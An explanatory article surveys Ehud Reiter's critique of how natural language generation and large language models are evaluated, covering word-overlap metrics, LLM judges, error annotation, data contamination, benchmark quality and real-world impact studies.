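# Ehud Reiter on evaluating large language models and natural language generation

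## Who Ehud Reiter is and how generated text is judged

Ehud Reiter is an emeritus professor of computing science at the University of Aberdeen. Since the late 1980s he has worked on natural language generation (NLG), the production of text by computer from data or other text, and he received a PhD in the subject in 1990. He joined Aberdeen in the 1990s and retired in 2026. The university's retirement notice, *Ehud Reiter*, highlights his healthcare projects. One produced personal stories that helped children with communication difficulties talk to teachers and classmates, and another produced updates for parents with a baby in a neonatal unit. Reiter also co-founded Arria NLG, a university spin-out whose software writes financial reports, business summaries and weather forecasts, and served as its chief scientist. He wrote a textbook on NLG with Robert Dale in 2000 and another alone in 2025.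 According to his website, he still co-edits *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL), a leading journal in language technology.

Much of Reiter's writing, in journals and on a long-running blog, is about how researchers evaluate the quality of generated text. Since 2022 he has argued that many published evaluations of large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind today's chatbots, are unsound, and that researchers should measure what these systems do for real users. His argument grew out of a dispute over how to score text that began long before ChatGPT.

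### From hand-written rules to language models

When Reiter entered the field, programmers wrote the rules that NLG systems followed. SumTime, an Aberdeen project of the early 2000s, drafted wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs this way. Reiter and Anja Belz, then at the University of Brighton, later used it as a test bed. Their paper *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (2009) gives a simplified version of a method, cruder than SumTime's own, that a forecaster gave the SumTime team. It starts with the first wind direction and speed in the data and then goes through the later readings. If the wind has turned by 45 degrees or more, the method adds "veering" for a clockwise turn or "backing" for an anticlockwise one, then the new direction, the new speed if that has changed by five knots or more, and a phrase for the time of day. The output, such as "NNW 13-18 becoming 08-13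 in the mid-afternoon", is ugly, but anyone who spots a wrong word can find the rule that produced it.

Neural systems learned from examples instead of following rules. In the late 2010s, the examples were pairs of data tables and human-written reports. An LLM learns from very large amounts of text of every kind, and a user only has to type a prompt. The output is almost always fluent. It is harder to tell whether it is true, complete and right for its reader, and the model has no explicit rules to inspect.

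In *NLG Evaluation*, Reiter (2026) traces how evaluation changed along with the technology, using the field's international conference. None of its 25 papers in 1990 tested a hypothesis with numbers. Authors instead argued from linguistics or engineering, for instance that one kind of grammar handled long-distance dependencies better. The 38 papers of 2000 used a mix of methods. By 2010, researchers in the wider field of language technology expected automatic scores, while NLG researchers insisted on human ratings. Both best papers of 2020 were about evaluation. For 2026, Reiter lists LLMs that score text and experts who mark errors. For 2036, he expects more study of real-world impact, more qualitative work such as interviews, and more safety testing.

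### Counting shared words

A metric is a formula or program that scores a generated text automatically. For most of this period, the popular metrics compared the text with a reference text that a human had written from the same input. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, both count overlapping words.

Take an invented case. A forecaster writes the reference "The wind will drop to ten knots by late evening". A system produces "The wind will rise to ten knots by late evening". BLEU is the share of the generated text's words, word pairs, triples and quadruples that also occur in the reference. Here that means 9 of 10 words, 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 quadruples. The usual formula multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root, with a penalty for texts shorter than the reference:

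(9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.66, on a scale from 0 to 1.

ROUGE instead measures how much of the reference appears in the generated text. ROUGE-2, which uses word pairs, gives 7/9, or 0.78. Suppose a second system produces a correct forecast, "By nightfall expect lighter winds of about 10 knots". It shares no word pair with the reference, so it scores zero on both metrics, lower than the forecast that has the wind going the wrong way.

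BLEU's designers meant it for large test sets, preferably with several references per text, and accidents like this one may average out over many texts. Researchers can test whether they do by having both metrics and people score the same systems, then checking whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together.

Reiter and Belz did this with the wind forecasts. In their second experiment, 14 experienced readers of offshore forecasts saw the raw data and rated texts from six systems and from professional forecasters on seven-point scales for clarity and accuracy. Three meteorologists wrote the reference texts. Five metrics correlated with the clarity ratings at 0.40 to 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Their correlations with the accuracy ratings were all negative, from −0.12 to −0.38, though none was statistically significant. An earlier experiment, with nine experienced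 and 21 inexperienced readers, varied the wording but not the content. The metrics did better there. Among the computer systems, BLEU correlated with the experienced readers' ratings at 0.70, and a variant called NIST at 0.84. Each correlation is based on at most seven data points, and Reiter and Belz concede that none would remain significant after a strict statistical correction. They concluded that such metrics may, with caution, be used to estimate language quality, but should not be used to judge content.

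Nine years later, Reiter gathered much more evidence in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (2018), which collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgement from 34 papers. He borrowed a method from medicine, where reviewers fix their search terms and inclusion criteria in advance. His thresholds for classifying the correlations also came from medicine. Doctors sometimes use a surrogate, such as viral load, in place of the outcome they care about, and a German health institute accepts a surrogate only if it correlates well with that outcome. Following the institute's classification, Reiter called correlations of 0.85 and above high, 0.70 to 0.85 medium, and anything lower low or negative.

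BLEU's correlations with human evaluations were mostly medium or high only when it was used to compare whole machine translation systems. They were lower for single texts and for NLG systems. Even for translation systems, the correlations varied widely. At the annual WMT translation contest, BLEU's correlation with human rankings for German to English was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013; for English to German it was −0.43 in 2009. The languages and the news domain stayed the same, so a good correlation in one year was a poor predictor of the next year's. Only one of the 34 papers compared system-level BLEU with how well people performed a task, and it found low or negative correlations throughout. Reiter concluded that developers of translation systems could use BLEU to reject bad ideas, but that a paper's main claim should not depend on it.

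These results describe systems that few people would use today, but the 2009 data also showed a more lasting problem with reference texts. Readers gave SumTime's forecasts 5.07 for accuracy and the professional forecasters' own texts 4.11, yet SumTime ranked fifth out of seven by BLEU. If a machine writes better than the person who wrote the reference, each improvement takes its text further from the reference and may lower its score. This is now common with LLMs. In *Challenges in Evaluating LLMs* (July 2024), Reiter gave the example of a machine translation that is better than a rushed job by an overworked novice. He made an exception for experimenters who can show that their references are very good. By that September, he was teaching students in a lecture titled *Evaluation* that BLEU and ROUGE were obsolete.

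### Asking people, or asking another model

The usual alternative was to ask crowdworkers, students or colleagues to rate a text's clarity or accuracy on a scale, or to rank several texts. Reiter has always had a low opinion of how researchers run these studies. The same lecture covers a protocol, used in dozens of papers, in which crowdworkers counted the factual errors in four-sentence extracts from basketball reports. The original paper reported 0.07 errors per extract. One replication found 0.66 and another found 1.525. The figure in the second replication fell to 0.06 when academics did the counting. A more careful method gave 0.5.

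LLM-as-judge is the use of one LLM to score the output of another system. A researcher writes a prompt that describes the quality to be judged and asks for a score. The method is cheap and fast, and it needs no reference text or crowdworkers. An early study cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) found that strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat more than 80% of the time. In *Future of NLG evaluation* (2023), Reiter suggested that LLMs might replace both BLEU and related metrics and the poorer kinds of human rating.

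A year later, Reiter (2024) went further in *Can LLM-based eval replace human evaluation?* He suspected that LLM scores may be more objective and more meaningful than ratings by crowdworkers or students, at least for common qualities such as readability, because these raters seldom resemble a system's real users and so even a well-run study of their opinions predicts little. This was a concession from someone who had spent two decades defending human evaluation. He still thought that an LLM should not grade its own output. He also still wanted experts or real users to judge subtler qualities such as safety, because his group had failed to get the LLMs of 2024 to reproduce experts' safety ratings of dietary advice.

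Reiter has since insisted that an evaluation method should be validated for the specific use at hand. In his 2026 survey, he finds that LLM judges work well in some cases and not in others, and complains that many researchers never check whether they work in their own case.

Some judges pass the check. *InsightPro* (2026), a study of software that proposes research ideas, had three experts score 72 ideas without knowing which system each came from. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with theirs at 0.59. A weaker model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.43. Soundness was the only criterion on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another, and it was also the one on which the experts agreed least. The average is therefore weak evidence that Astra can catch unsound ideas.

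The result of a check also depends on which humans supply the ratings. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated. One judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality rated, and with the crowdworkers' at 0.03 to 0.07. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's did. The crowdworkers were not answering at random, since each agreed well with the other four. But their ratings carried no detectable information about which of the 16 systems had written a summary, which is what researchers normally want to know. This is a very direct test of Reiter's concession, and it supports him. However, the study used only one dataset, the experts had seen each other's first scores before settling their own, and Narayanan does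 not claim that either panel was right.

Other 2026 studies show why checking a judge on one task isn't enough to trust it on another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges over 541,000 judgments, and some moved as many as 14 places in the ranking from one benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) to another. It also found that raw agreement with humans overstates how well a judge performs. If 80% of answers are acceptable, a judge that approves everything agrees with humans 80% of the time without detecting a single bad answer. Correcting for chance agreement lowered every judge's figure by 33 to 41 percentage points. However, judges' preference for long answers, which was large in 2023, was close to zero in all 21.

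Consistency is a poor substitute for validation. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured whether seven judges' verdicts stay the same when irrelevant features such as length or format change, and whether they change when the relevant content does. Among judges that did well on the first measure, the typical scores were 0.945 on that measure and 0.319 on the second. They tended to notice when a claim had been broadened, but largely missed when it had been stated more firmly.

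Reiter's rule that an LLM should not grade its own output also holds up, but it may not go far enough. LLMs favour their own output, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work that traces part of this bias to how familiar the text is. A judge from another company could share that bias. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) shows the caution Reiter asks for. It rescored each medical model using only judges from other providers, then had clinicians rate a sample, on the grounds that LLMs share errors and can agree while all being wrong.

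### Marking the errors one by one

Reiter trusts error annotation, in which informed readers mark and classify each mistake in a text, more than any rating. He recommended it over rating scales in *Lets use error annotations to evaluate systems!* (Reiter, 2022). By then he and Craig Thomson, also at Aberdeen, had worked out a procedure for computer-written basketball reports. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) describes it as follows.

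1. Candidates take a paid test on a text with known errors, and must find at least 70% of them. Of 18 crowdworkers who tried, ten made no effort and four failed. Three went on to do the work.
2. Three annotators read each report separately and mark everything that is false. They check against the real world, using any source they like, so a lucky guess that turns out true is no error.
3. They put each error in one of six categories: number, name, word, context, not checkable, or other. They also supply a correction.
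4. Where there are several ways to fix a sentence, they choose the one with the fewest changes. If a report gives Solomon Hill's 30 points and 6 rebounds to Lou Williams, that is one wrong name and not two wrong numbers.
5. The researchers merge the three versions by majority.

The context category covers errors that a simple fact-checker would miss. One example text says that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas added 15. Thomas did score 15, but the wording implies that he played for the Grizzlies, when he played for the other team.

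In 21 reports averaging 289 words, the annotators found 418 errors, about 20 per report, but Thomson and Reiter reckoned that a publishable story needs fewer than one. The annotators agreed well on the type of error (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Annotation cost about $30 a report plus half an hour of a researcher's time. The results show developers what to fix, which an average rating of 3.8 does not, and give researchers an answer key for testing cheaper methods. Thomson and Reiter used theirs to test an automatic accuracy metric on which earlier systems had scored above 90%. The metric caught 34% of the number errors, 39% of the name errors and none of the errors in other categories.

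They then invited others to do better. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, report that the best automatic entry found 69% of the errors, and one person working from software's suggestions found 84%. No automatic entry found any context errors. Those programs are well behind current LLMs, so the percentages are weak evidence of what an LLM judge could catch now, but the answer key would still be a good way to test one.

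Few NLG researchers took up the protocol, but machine translation researchers adopted a closely related one, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Reiter (2024) was delighted, as he wrote in *MQM shows the power of a gold-standard evaluation*. Under MQM, professional translators mark each error in a translation and give it a category and a severity, and the score is usually a count weighted by severity. MQM replaced a method in which crowdworkers who knew only one of the two languages compared a translation with a reference. Narayanan recounts a 2021 study which found that MQM ranked translation systems substantially differently from the crowdworkers.

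Reiter was most pleased that a whole community had settled on one standard, as doctors might settle on five-year survival, because cheaper methods can then be tested against it. One team prompted GPT-4 with a description of MQM and a few examples, and showed that its scores tracked the experts' scores better than any rival metric in a 2023 contest. Another team simplified the marking so that people with less training could do it. The standard also keeps improving. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) found that a second pass over existing annotations picks up errors the first one missed.

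Reiter bases his case for MQM as a gold standard on its acceptance by machine translation researchers, rather than on a study linking MQM scores to how translations affect their users. He also notes that MQM doesn't work well for literary translation, because good literary translators add and omit things on purpose and MQM counts these changes as mistakes.

Only two kinds of evaluation measure a text's effects. In a task-based evaluation, people use the text to do something. For example, Reiter's colleagues showed doctors computer-written summaries of babies' clinical data and compared their treatment decisions with the correct ones. In an impact evaluation, researchers deploy the system and measure a key performance indicator (KPI), a real-world quantity that users care about, such as the time a report takes to write. Reiter ranks impact evaluation highest and holds that no LLM can replace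 it, since it consists of observing real use. It is also the most expensive kind. Reiter and Belz report that the study with the doctors cost about £20,000 and took six months, while a trial of computer-written letters to smokers cost £75,000 and took 20 months.

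## Why Reiter distrusts many published LLM results

Because studies of real use are expensive, most published claims about LLMs rest on benchmark scores. Reiter's most basic worry about these scores is that the answers may have been in the model's training data.

### How test items reach a model

Data contamination is a model's exposure to test material before the test. In *I’m very worried about data contamination*, Reiter explains that the best-known way this happens is through training, because developers train LLMs on a large part of the web, where many test sets are published. For years, researchers tested summarisation systems on CNN and Daily Mail articles and their published highlights, or asked a system to produce the first sentence of a BBC story from the rest. An LLM that has memorised those articles could get a perfect score that doesn't show how well it summarises new ones.

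Researchers also leak test items through their prompts. If they ask a chatbot to compare a generated text with a reference text, and the company trains on users' conversations, the reference becomes training data. Some LLMs also search the web while they answer, so they can find test items online even if their training ended years ago. Even if one team is careful, another may already have posted the same items on GitHub, a site for sharing code, or pasted them into the same model.

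Reiter tells students to look for test data that isn't online, and gives the example of a system that writes sports reports. If a researcher tests an LLM on tables of points and rebounds from professional basketball games, journalists have already written about those games. A good report might be based on their articles, which may be in the model's training data, instead of on the table. Reiter suggests using matches between schools, which no sportswriter has covered. A correct score must then come from the table, and an injury that isn't in the table is almost certainly made up.

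The switch has drawbacks. There is no published report to use as a reference text, so the researcher needs people to check the output against the data, as Thomson and Reiter's annotators did. The researcher must also keep the data away from any service that trains on prompts and, if the model can search, make sure the school hasn't posted a match report. Even then, a model that does well on school matches may do worse on professional ones, where readers expect more background on the players and the season.

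Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, measured how often researchers leaked data during ChatGPT's first year. OpenAI said it might train on what people typed into the ChatGPT website, but not on what programmers sent through its API, so the team counted a paper as leaking data if its authors had used the website. Of the 255 papers they found, they judged 212 relevant, and 90 of those (42%) had leaked data. (Reiter's post gives 216 instead of 212, which still rounds to 42%.) The leaks came to about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, assuming that researchers used a whole dataset unless they said otherwise.

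"Leaked" here means only that OpenAI was free to train on the data. The survey can't show whether it did, and Reiter notes that a leak didn't necessarily ruin an experiment. Most of the papers that leaked data date from before March 2023, when OpenAI released the ChatGPT API. The survey is now mostly useful as a record of how little attention researchers gave to leaks. In 2024, Reiter made the same complaint about a Google paper on using LLMs to communicate with patients, writing that some of its test data came from the web and that it didn't mention contamination.

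More recently, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured contamination directly. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, they searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates. These are training items worded differently from a test item but close enough in content that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different function that does the same job. They searched all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the earlier data, and found duplicates of every MBPP exercise and of 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicates.

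The MBPP figure is less worrying than it sounds, because programmers often flatten lists, and a model that has seen it done has arguably just learned some programming. An experiment on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories, is more worrying. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of half the questions. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model hadn't seen, but stayed flat on a separate benchmark of detective puzzles. The model got better at MuSR without any visible gain in the wider skill. When the team mixed in duplicates at their estimate of the natural rate, four per 10,000 training items, accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points.

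I would not subtract ten points from anyone's published score, though.

Olmo 3 started close to random guessing on the detective puzzles, so that comparison could have missed a real improvement. The team also found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's training data, so the experiment shows only what contamination at that rate can do.

### Problems with no published answer

The best reply to Reiter is that models now solve problems whose answers nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 such problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. With web search and the ability to run code, GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, for about $116 in total. Without web search it got 46. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 with or without it.

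One problem is to find the Page time, a quantity from black hole physics, of a system in four-dimensional spacetime. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. The solver has to find or recall that paper, adapt its equations, and write a program to solve them, taking care at points where the equations break down. This took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used formulas that hold only in five dimensions and got the wrong answer.

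Spiesberger and colleagues count training items that supply the key insight as contamination, so by their standard the five-dimensional paper might qualify. But physicists work from earlier papers too, and here remembering the paper wasn't enough. Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once. They also concede that some of their experts used AI tools to solve the problems, so they can't rule out that some answers leaked. Still, leaks are a poor explanation for Astra's score. The team first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that Astra was right and the experts' solutions contained errors. A model repeating leaked solutions would have repeated those errors.

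Mathematics provides an even cleaner case. In 2026 OpenAI's Astra model constructed a non-sofic group, an algebraic object that researchers had not known to exist, so it had no answer to memorise. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Astra also converted the proof into Lean, a language in which a program checks every logical step, so nobody has to trust OpenAI's scoring.

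If a model trained on the test items, its score is poor evidence of ability, just as a leaked exam can't show which students would have passed anyway. Reiter's argument is a reason to distrust the score, but it doesn't predict that the model would fail a fresh test. When Chandra and colleagues did roughly what Reiter tells students to do, the best models did very well.

It is less clear how far this carries over to Reiter's own field. A program can check the answer to a physics calculation, but a letter to a patient can be wrong in many ways that no answer key covers. eWeek reports that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of LLMs, applauded Astra's proofs but similarly warned that cancer research and most real-world decisions lack the right-or-wrong feedback and endless practice material that mathematics offers.

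### What a good benchmark needs

Unseen test data is only one of the conditions that Reiter (2025), in *We need better LLM benchmarks*, sets for a good benchmark:

1. The scoring is correct. MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions, has so many errors that about 90% may be the highest possible score.
2. The test data hasn't leaked.
3. The tasks are hard enough to separate good models from each other.
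4. The scoring doesn't use outdated metrics such as BLEU.
5. Other groups can repeat the test. Publishing the data would contaminate it, so Reiter would share it only with groups that agree to keep it confidential.
6. The developers state accurately what the benchmark tests. Producing the first sentence of a BBC story, for example, is not the same as summarising it.

Companies usually report results on a suite of benchmarks. Reiter wants a suite to cover many abilities, with perhaps half of its tests involving real applications. He thought Stanford's HELM Lite was unbalanced because it had seven tests of knowledge, two of mathematics and one of translation. He saw nothing that looked like a real application in the language tests used by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Someone choosing an LLM to summarise doctors' consultations would learn little from either suite. In a postscript, he adds that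 the major reasoning benchmarks don't check whether a model can say "I don't know", which it often needs to do when real data is incomplete or wrong.

Even good benchmarks don't stay useful for long. In January 2025 Reiter praised FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, as a benchmark that met his criteria. OpenAI reported in its 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. Scores on TheoPhysEval are also close to the maximum, and its problems are now online, where future models can train on them.

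Scoring errors can also make models look worse than they are, as they nearly did with Astra's physics answers. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade leading physics benchmarks. They found broken evaluations, and they found that models were close to the maximum score. Reiter's complaint about sloppy benchmarks therefore applies to results that understate models' abilities as well as to hype.

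In his 2026 survey, Reiter writes that many benchmarks lack construct validity, meaning that they don't measure what they claim to measure. He cites *Measuring what matters*, in which Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading AI conferences and concluded that very few offer rigorous evaluations. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria and found large differences in quality.

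A test can lack construct validity even if nobody has leaked it. Reiter cites a 2026 paper by Mohammad Asadi and colleagues, *Mirage*, which shows that LLMs can get very high scores on a benchmark without the input data. The models use subtle clues in the wording of the questions. To take an invented example, a model asked "Which lung is the tumour in?" can infer that there is a tumour in a lung without seeing a scan. Benchmark designers could easily check for this by running their tests with the input removed. But a model that can guess without a scan may still read scans well, so here too a bad test doesn't show whether the model has the ability.

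Reiter also worries that companies such as OpenAI fund a lot of evaluation research and want their own systems to do well. In 2025 Meta's Llama 4 team submitted 27 private variants of its model to Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. This inflated the score and made it harder to distinguish the team's best performer from the model that Meta released. Company involvement doesn't always have this effect. One of the two coordinators of TheoPhysEval works at Google DeepMind, but the Google model in the study, admittedly one of the company's smaller ones, came third.

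### Experiments that nobody can repeat

Other researchers could catch many of these problems by repeating published experiments, but they often can't repeat them. Reiter cites a 2023 paper he wrote with Belz, Thomson and Simon Mille, whose title refers to a "reproducibility crisis" in human evaluation. One reason, he writes, is that authors don't support attempts to replicate their work. When replications do go ahead, the results can differ widely, as they did for the crowdworkers' error counts in basketball reports. Reiter also cites a 2024 paper he wrote with Thomson and Belz for the claim that many experiments are poorly designed, poorly run or distorted by bugs. He wrote both papers with regular collaborators, so they are not independent support for his view.

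Closed models add a problem that even well-meaning authors can't fix. A company can change a model at any time, so an experiment with GPT-4 in January may give a different result in July. The company can also withdraw the model. Reiter once reviewed a paper that used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that had been very popular, and couldn't find the model anywhere. Even the paper's authors could no longer repeat the experiment.

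He suggests using open models, which researchers can download and keep, but notes that reviewers may then object that the study left out the best systems. The objection has some merit. With web search, the two open models in TheoPhysEval solved 27 and 21 of the 50 problems, while Astra solved 49. A physicist who had tested only the open models would have badly underestimated what AI could do in 2026.

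### Research culture and the flood of papers

Reiter has made these complaints for years, and others have made similar ones, with little effect. In *Hard to Change Poor Research Culture*, he blames habit. A senior researcher once told him that she agreed with his concerns in principle but wouldn't change her methods because the field accepted them. Psychologists and medical researchers treat experimental design as a core skill, but he thinks many language technology researchers care about models and prompts and treat the experiment as an afterthought, perhaps copying an old one without asking whether it still works for LLMs.

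Medicine shows that such habits can change. Its top journals jointly decided to accept only preregistered trials, whose designs researchers had entered in a public database before starting. This makes it harder for researchers to look at the results and then pick whichever outcome came out best. Preregistration became widespread because researchers wanted to publish in those journals, which suggests that editors' requirements may matter more than researchers' values.

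Reiter doubts that language technology will follow. Most papers go through ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system shared by the main conferences, and its organisers are struggling with a surge in submissions and a shortage of experienced reviewers. The conferences' earlier effort, which included reproducibility checklists, achieved little, and they seem to have largely dropped it. He thinks a smaller venue such as TACL might more easily insist on rigour, but sees limited interest there too.

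As a TACL editor, Reiter desk-rejects some papers, which means turning them down without sending them to reviewers. He reports in *Desk rejection is an unfortunate necessity* that this happens to two thirds of submissions in some months. He was dubious at first, having had papers of his own unfairly rejected this way. The most common reason is format. An extreme example is a 40-page Word document unrelated to language technology, which he assumes an AI agent sent to many journals at once. Editors also reject papers that are off topic, weak or written by an LLM, and Reiter wants to catch invented citations as well. In November 2026 he added another reason for rejection, which is that an editor can't understand the paper after 10 to 15 minutes.

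TACL allows authors to use AI to polish their writing, find related work and brainstorm. Editors check by hand whether an LLM wrote the whole of a suspected paper, because Reiter considers it bad practice to reject a paper only because a detection program flagged it. He finds that LLM-written papers often have good sentences but paragraphs that don't form an argument. Sophisticated prose is no longer much of a guide to quality. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) describes a study which found that papers with more complex language used to be more likely to be published, but that this link disappeared after LLMs arrived.

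Nihar Shah, an editor at another journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), questioned authors directly about their papers. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that he picked ten papers that were due for desk rejection in August 2026 and invited their authors to a conversation. Authors from seven papers turned up, and those from three couldn't answer basic questions about their own work, such as what problem it addressed or what a symbol meant. Shah rejected all ten papers. He had chosen papers that were already due for rejection, so the result doesn't show how common this is among submissions in general.

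Reiter blames incentives for the flood of papers. Early-career researchers hear that they need a certain number of papers to start a PhD, finish one or get a good job. Some submit large numbers of LLM-written papers and hope that a few get through, perhaps because a reviewer has used an LLM to write the review, and LLMs tend to favour LLM-written papers. Others write their own papers but aim for many mediocre ones. Reiter reckons that one good paper is worth a hundred mediocre ones to science, but ten mediocre ones look better on a CV. Desk rejection doesn't solve that problem, and editors who decide in 15 minutes are more likely to turn down unusual work. TMLR limits submissions instead. Researchers who submit only single-author papers may send it two a year, or four if they also review or edit for the journal.

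## Whether test scores predict usefulness in practice

Even a benchmark that met all of Reiter's conditions would not show a hospital whether software saves doctors time or prevents mistakes. In *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact* (2026), an opinion piece in *Computational Linguistics*, Reiter argues that researchers should sometimes test this by deploying systems and measuring changes in key performance indicators, and that they almost never do.

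Researchers who compete on a test score work on what the test measures, which is only part of what users need, so the score can rise without helping anyone. Reiter cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. For example, a system that summarises medical consultations might score higher by copying the style of the reference texts, while doctors spend just as long correcting its output. Francesco Moramarco, one of Reiter's PhD students, tested how well various metrics predict that correction time. According to a comment on Reiter's 2023 post *We should evaluate real-world impact!*, none predicted it well. The best was edit distance, a simple count of the changes needed to turn one text into another, which beat more sophisticated metrics such as BERTScore. The study used mock consultations with actors, though, and Reiter had never seen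 a paper that compared metric scores with real-world impact.

### Four ways to measure impact

Reiter's group tested STOP in a randomised controlled trial, the most trusted study design in medicine. STOP turned a smoker's answers to a questionnaire into a personal letter about quitting. The team randomly divided 2,553 smokers into three groups. One group received STOP's letters, another a fixed letter, and the third only a note thanking them for taking part. After six months the team asked who had stopped smoking and checked the answers with a saliva test.

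The fixed letter did best. In that group 37 of 846 people had quit (4.4%), against 30 of 857 (3.5%) in the STOP group. The difference isn't statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show that personal letters are worse. It found no benefit from them either, though with so few quitters it could easily have missed a real benefit of one percentage point. Reiter, Robertson and Osman (2003) reported this plainly in *Lessons from a failure* and remarked that AI papers rarely report negative results.

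Websites use a similar design called A/B testing, in which different visitors see different versions of a page. Russell and Gillespie tested machine translation this way in 2016, on an e-commerce site that translated its customers' reviews. They randomly assigned 88,106 visitors to a generic translation system or one customised for the site. Visitors who saw the customised translations viewed more pages and put more in their carts, and their visits led to a purchase 8.7% more often. Sales are a KPI for the site, but they don't measure accuracy, because a translation that softened bad reviews might also increase sales.

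Moramarco calculated how long 20 doctors spent writing summaries of real consultations, then measured over seven months how long the same doctors spent editing computer-generated drafts. Editing was 9% faster than writing, and a check of 20 summaries of each kind found slightly fewer mistakes in the edited ones. Reiter doubts that a 9% saving would justify the system's cost. Moramarco used BART, an older language model, and Reiter's post *Examples of evaluating real-world impact* cites a 2025 medical study in which another tool cut writing time by 20%. This before-and-after design is cheap because it can use records that an organisation already keeps, but anything else that changed during the seven months could have affected the times.

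If nobody did a task before a system was built for it, researchers have nothing to compare the system with and can only observe how it performs in use. Nygaard and colleagues (2024) built a system that alerts credit officers to news about companies that have borrowed money. A manual check of 3,500 alerts found that 23% gave the officers new information. Whether 23% is good depends on how long it takes to dismiss the other alerts and how much important news the system missed.

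### How rarely researchers do this

To find out how common such studies are, Reiter searched the ACL Anthology, the main online archive of research papers on language technology. He started with the 122 papers in the 2024 Industry Track of EMNLP, a large conference, because papers about real applications seemed most likely to contain impact evaluations. Ten of them contained one. He then looked for terms in titles and abstracts that would find such papers elsewhere, but the best two, "A/B test" and "deployed", matched only six of the ten.

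Reiter searched all 105,850 papers in the Anthology for those two terms and three others, such as "clinical trial". He checked the 537 results and found 41 papers with numbers from a deployed system. The four Industry Track papers that the keywords had missed bring the total to 45, or 0.04% of the archive.

The true figure is probably higher. If the keywords miss 40% of impact studies everywhere, the 41 papers are 60% of the total, which is then about 68 papers, or 0.06%. Reiter's best estimate is 0.1%, with a range of 0.05% to 0.2%, so it rests partly on judgement. The wide range is sensible, because the 60% comes from a very small sample, in which the keywords found six papers out of ten. They could plausibly find anything from 26% to 88% of impact studies, which would put the total between 47 and 156 papers.

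The survey has other limits. Reiter counted only quantitative studies and left out medical journals, which do publish trials of language software. The Anthology also contains many papers on theory and linguistics, and he agrees that an impact evaluation would make no sense for those. The 8% in the Industry Track is therefore a fairer measure of neglect than the 0.1%.

The way researchers write up these studies supports Reiter's complaint better than the percentage does. Only 14 of the 45 papers gave their impact study at least half a page and a table or figure. None of the 45 appeared in a journal. The only clinical trial was Reiter's own smoking study. One team described its metric scores at length but gave only a few sentences to a live test in which delivery defects fell by 8.79%, a result Reiter found far more impressive than the scores.

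### Programmers as a test case

After Reiter complained that benchmarks don't measure usefulness, several people told him that coding might be an exception, since so many programmers use LLMs. In response, he compared a good benchmark with a good study of people at work in *Do LLM coding benchmarks measure real-world utility?* (Reiter, 2025).

The benchmark, SWE-bench, gives a model a real bug report or feature request from a software project and runs tests on the code the model writes. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a popular version as 500 Python problems, mostly simple bug fixes. Reiter thought SWE-bench was the best coding benchmark he knew of, but it doesn't check whether code is clear, secure or fast, how long people need to debug it, or how well the model works with a human.

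The study, by Pandey and colleagues (2024), followed 26 engineers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, on real projects. They saved about a third of their time on the tasks they used it for, with the most savings on documentation and repetitive work and the least on debugging and restructuring code. Reiter suspected a third was too high, because people may work harder when they know researchers are watching. He knew of no data on whether a model that does well on SWE-bench would also do well in a study like this one.

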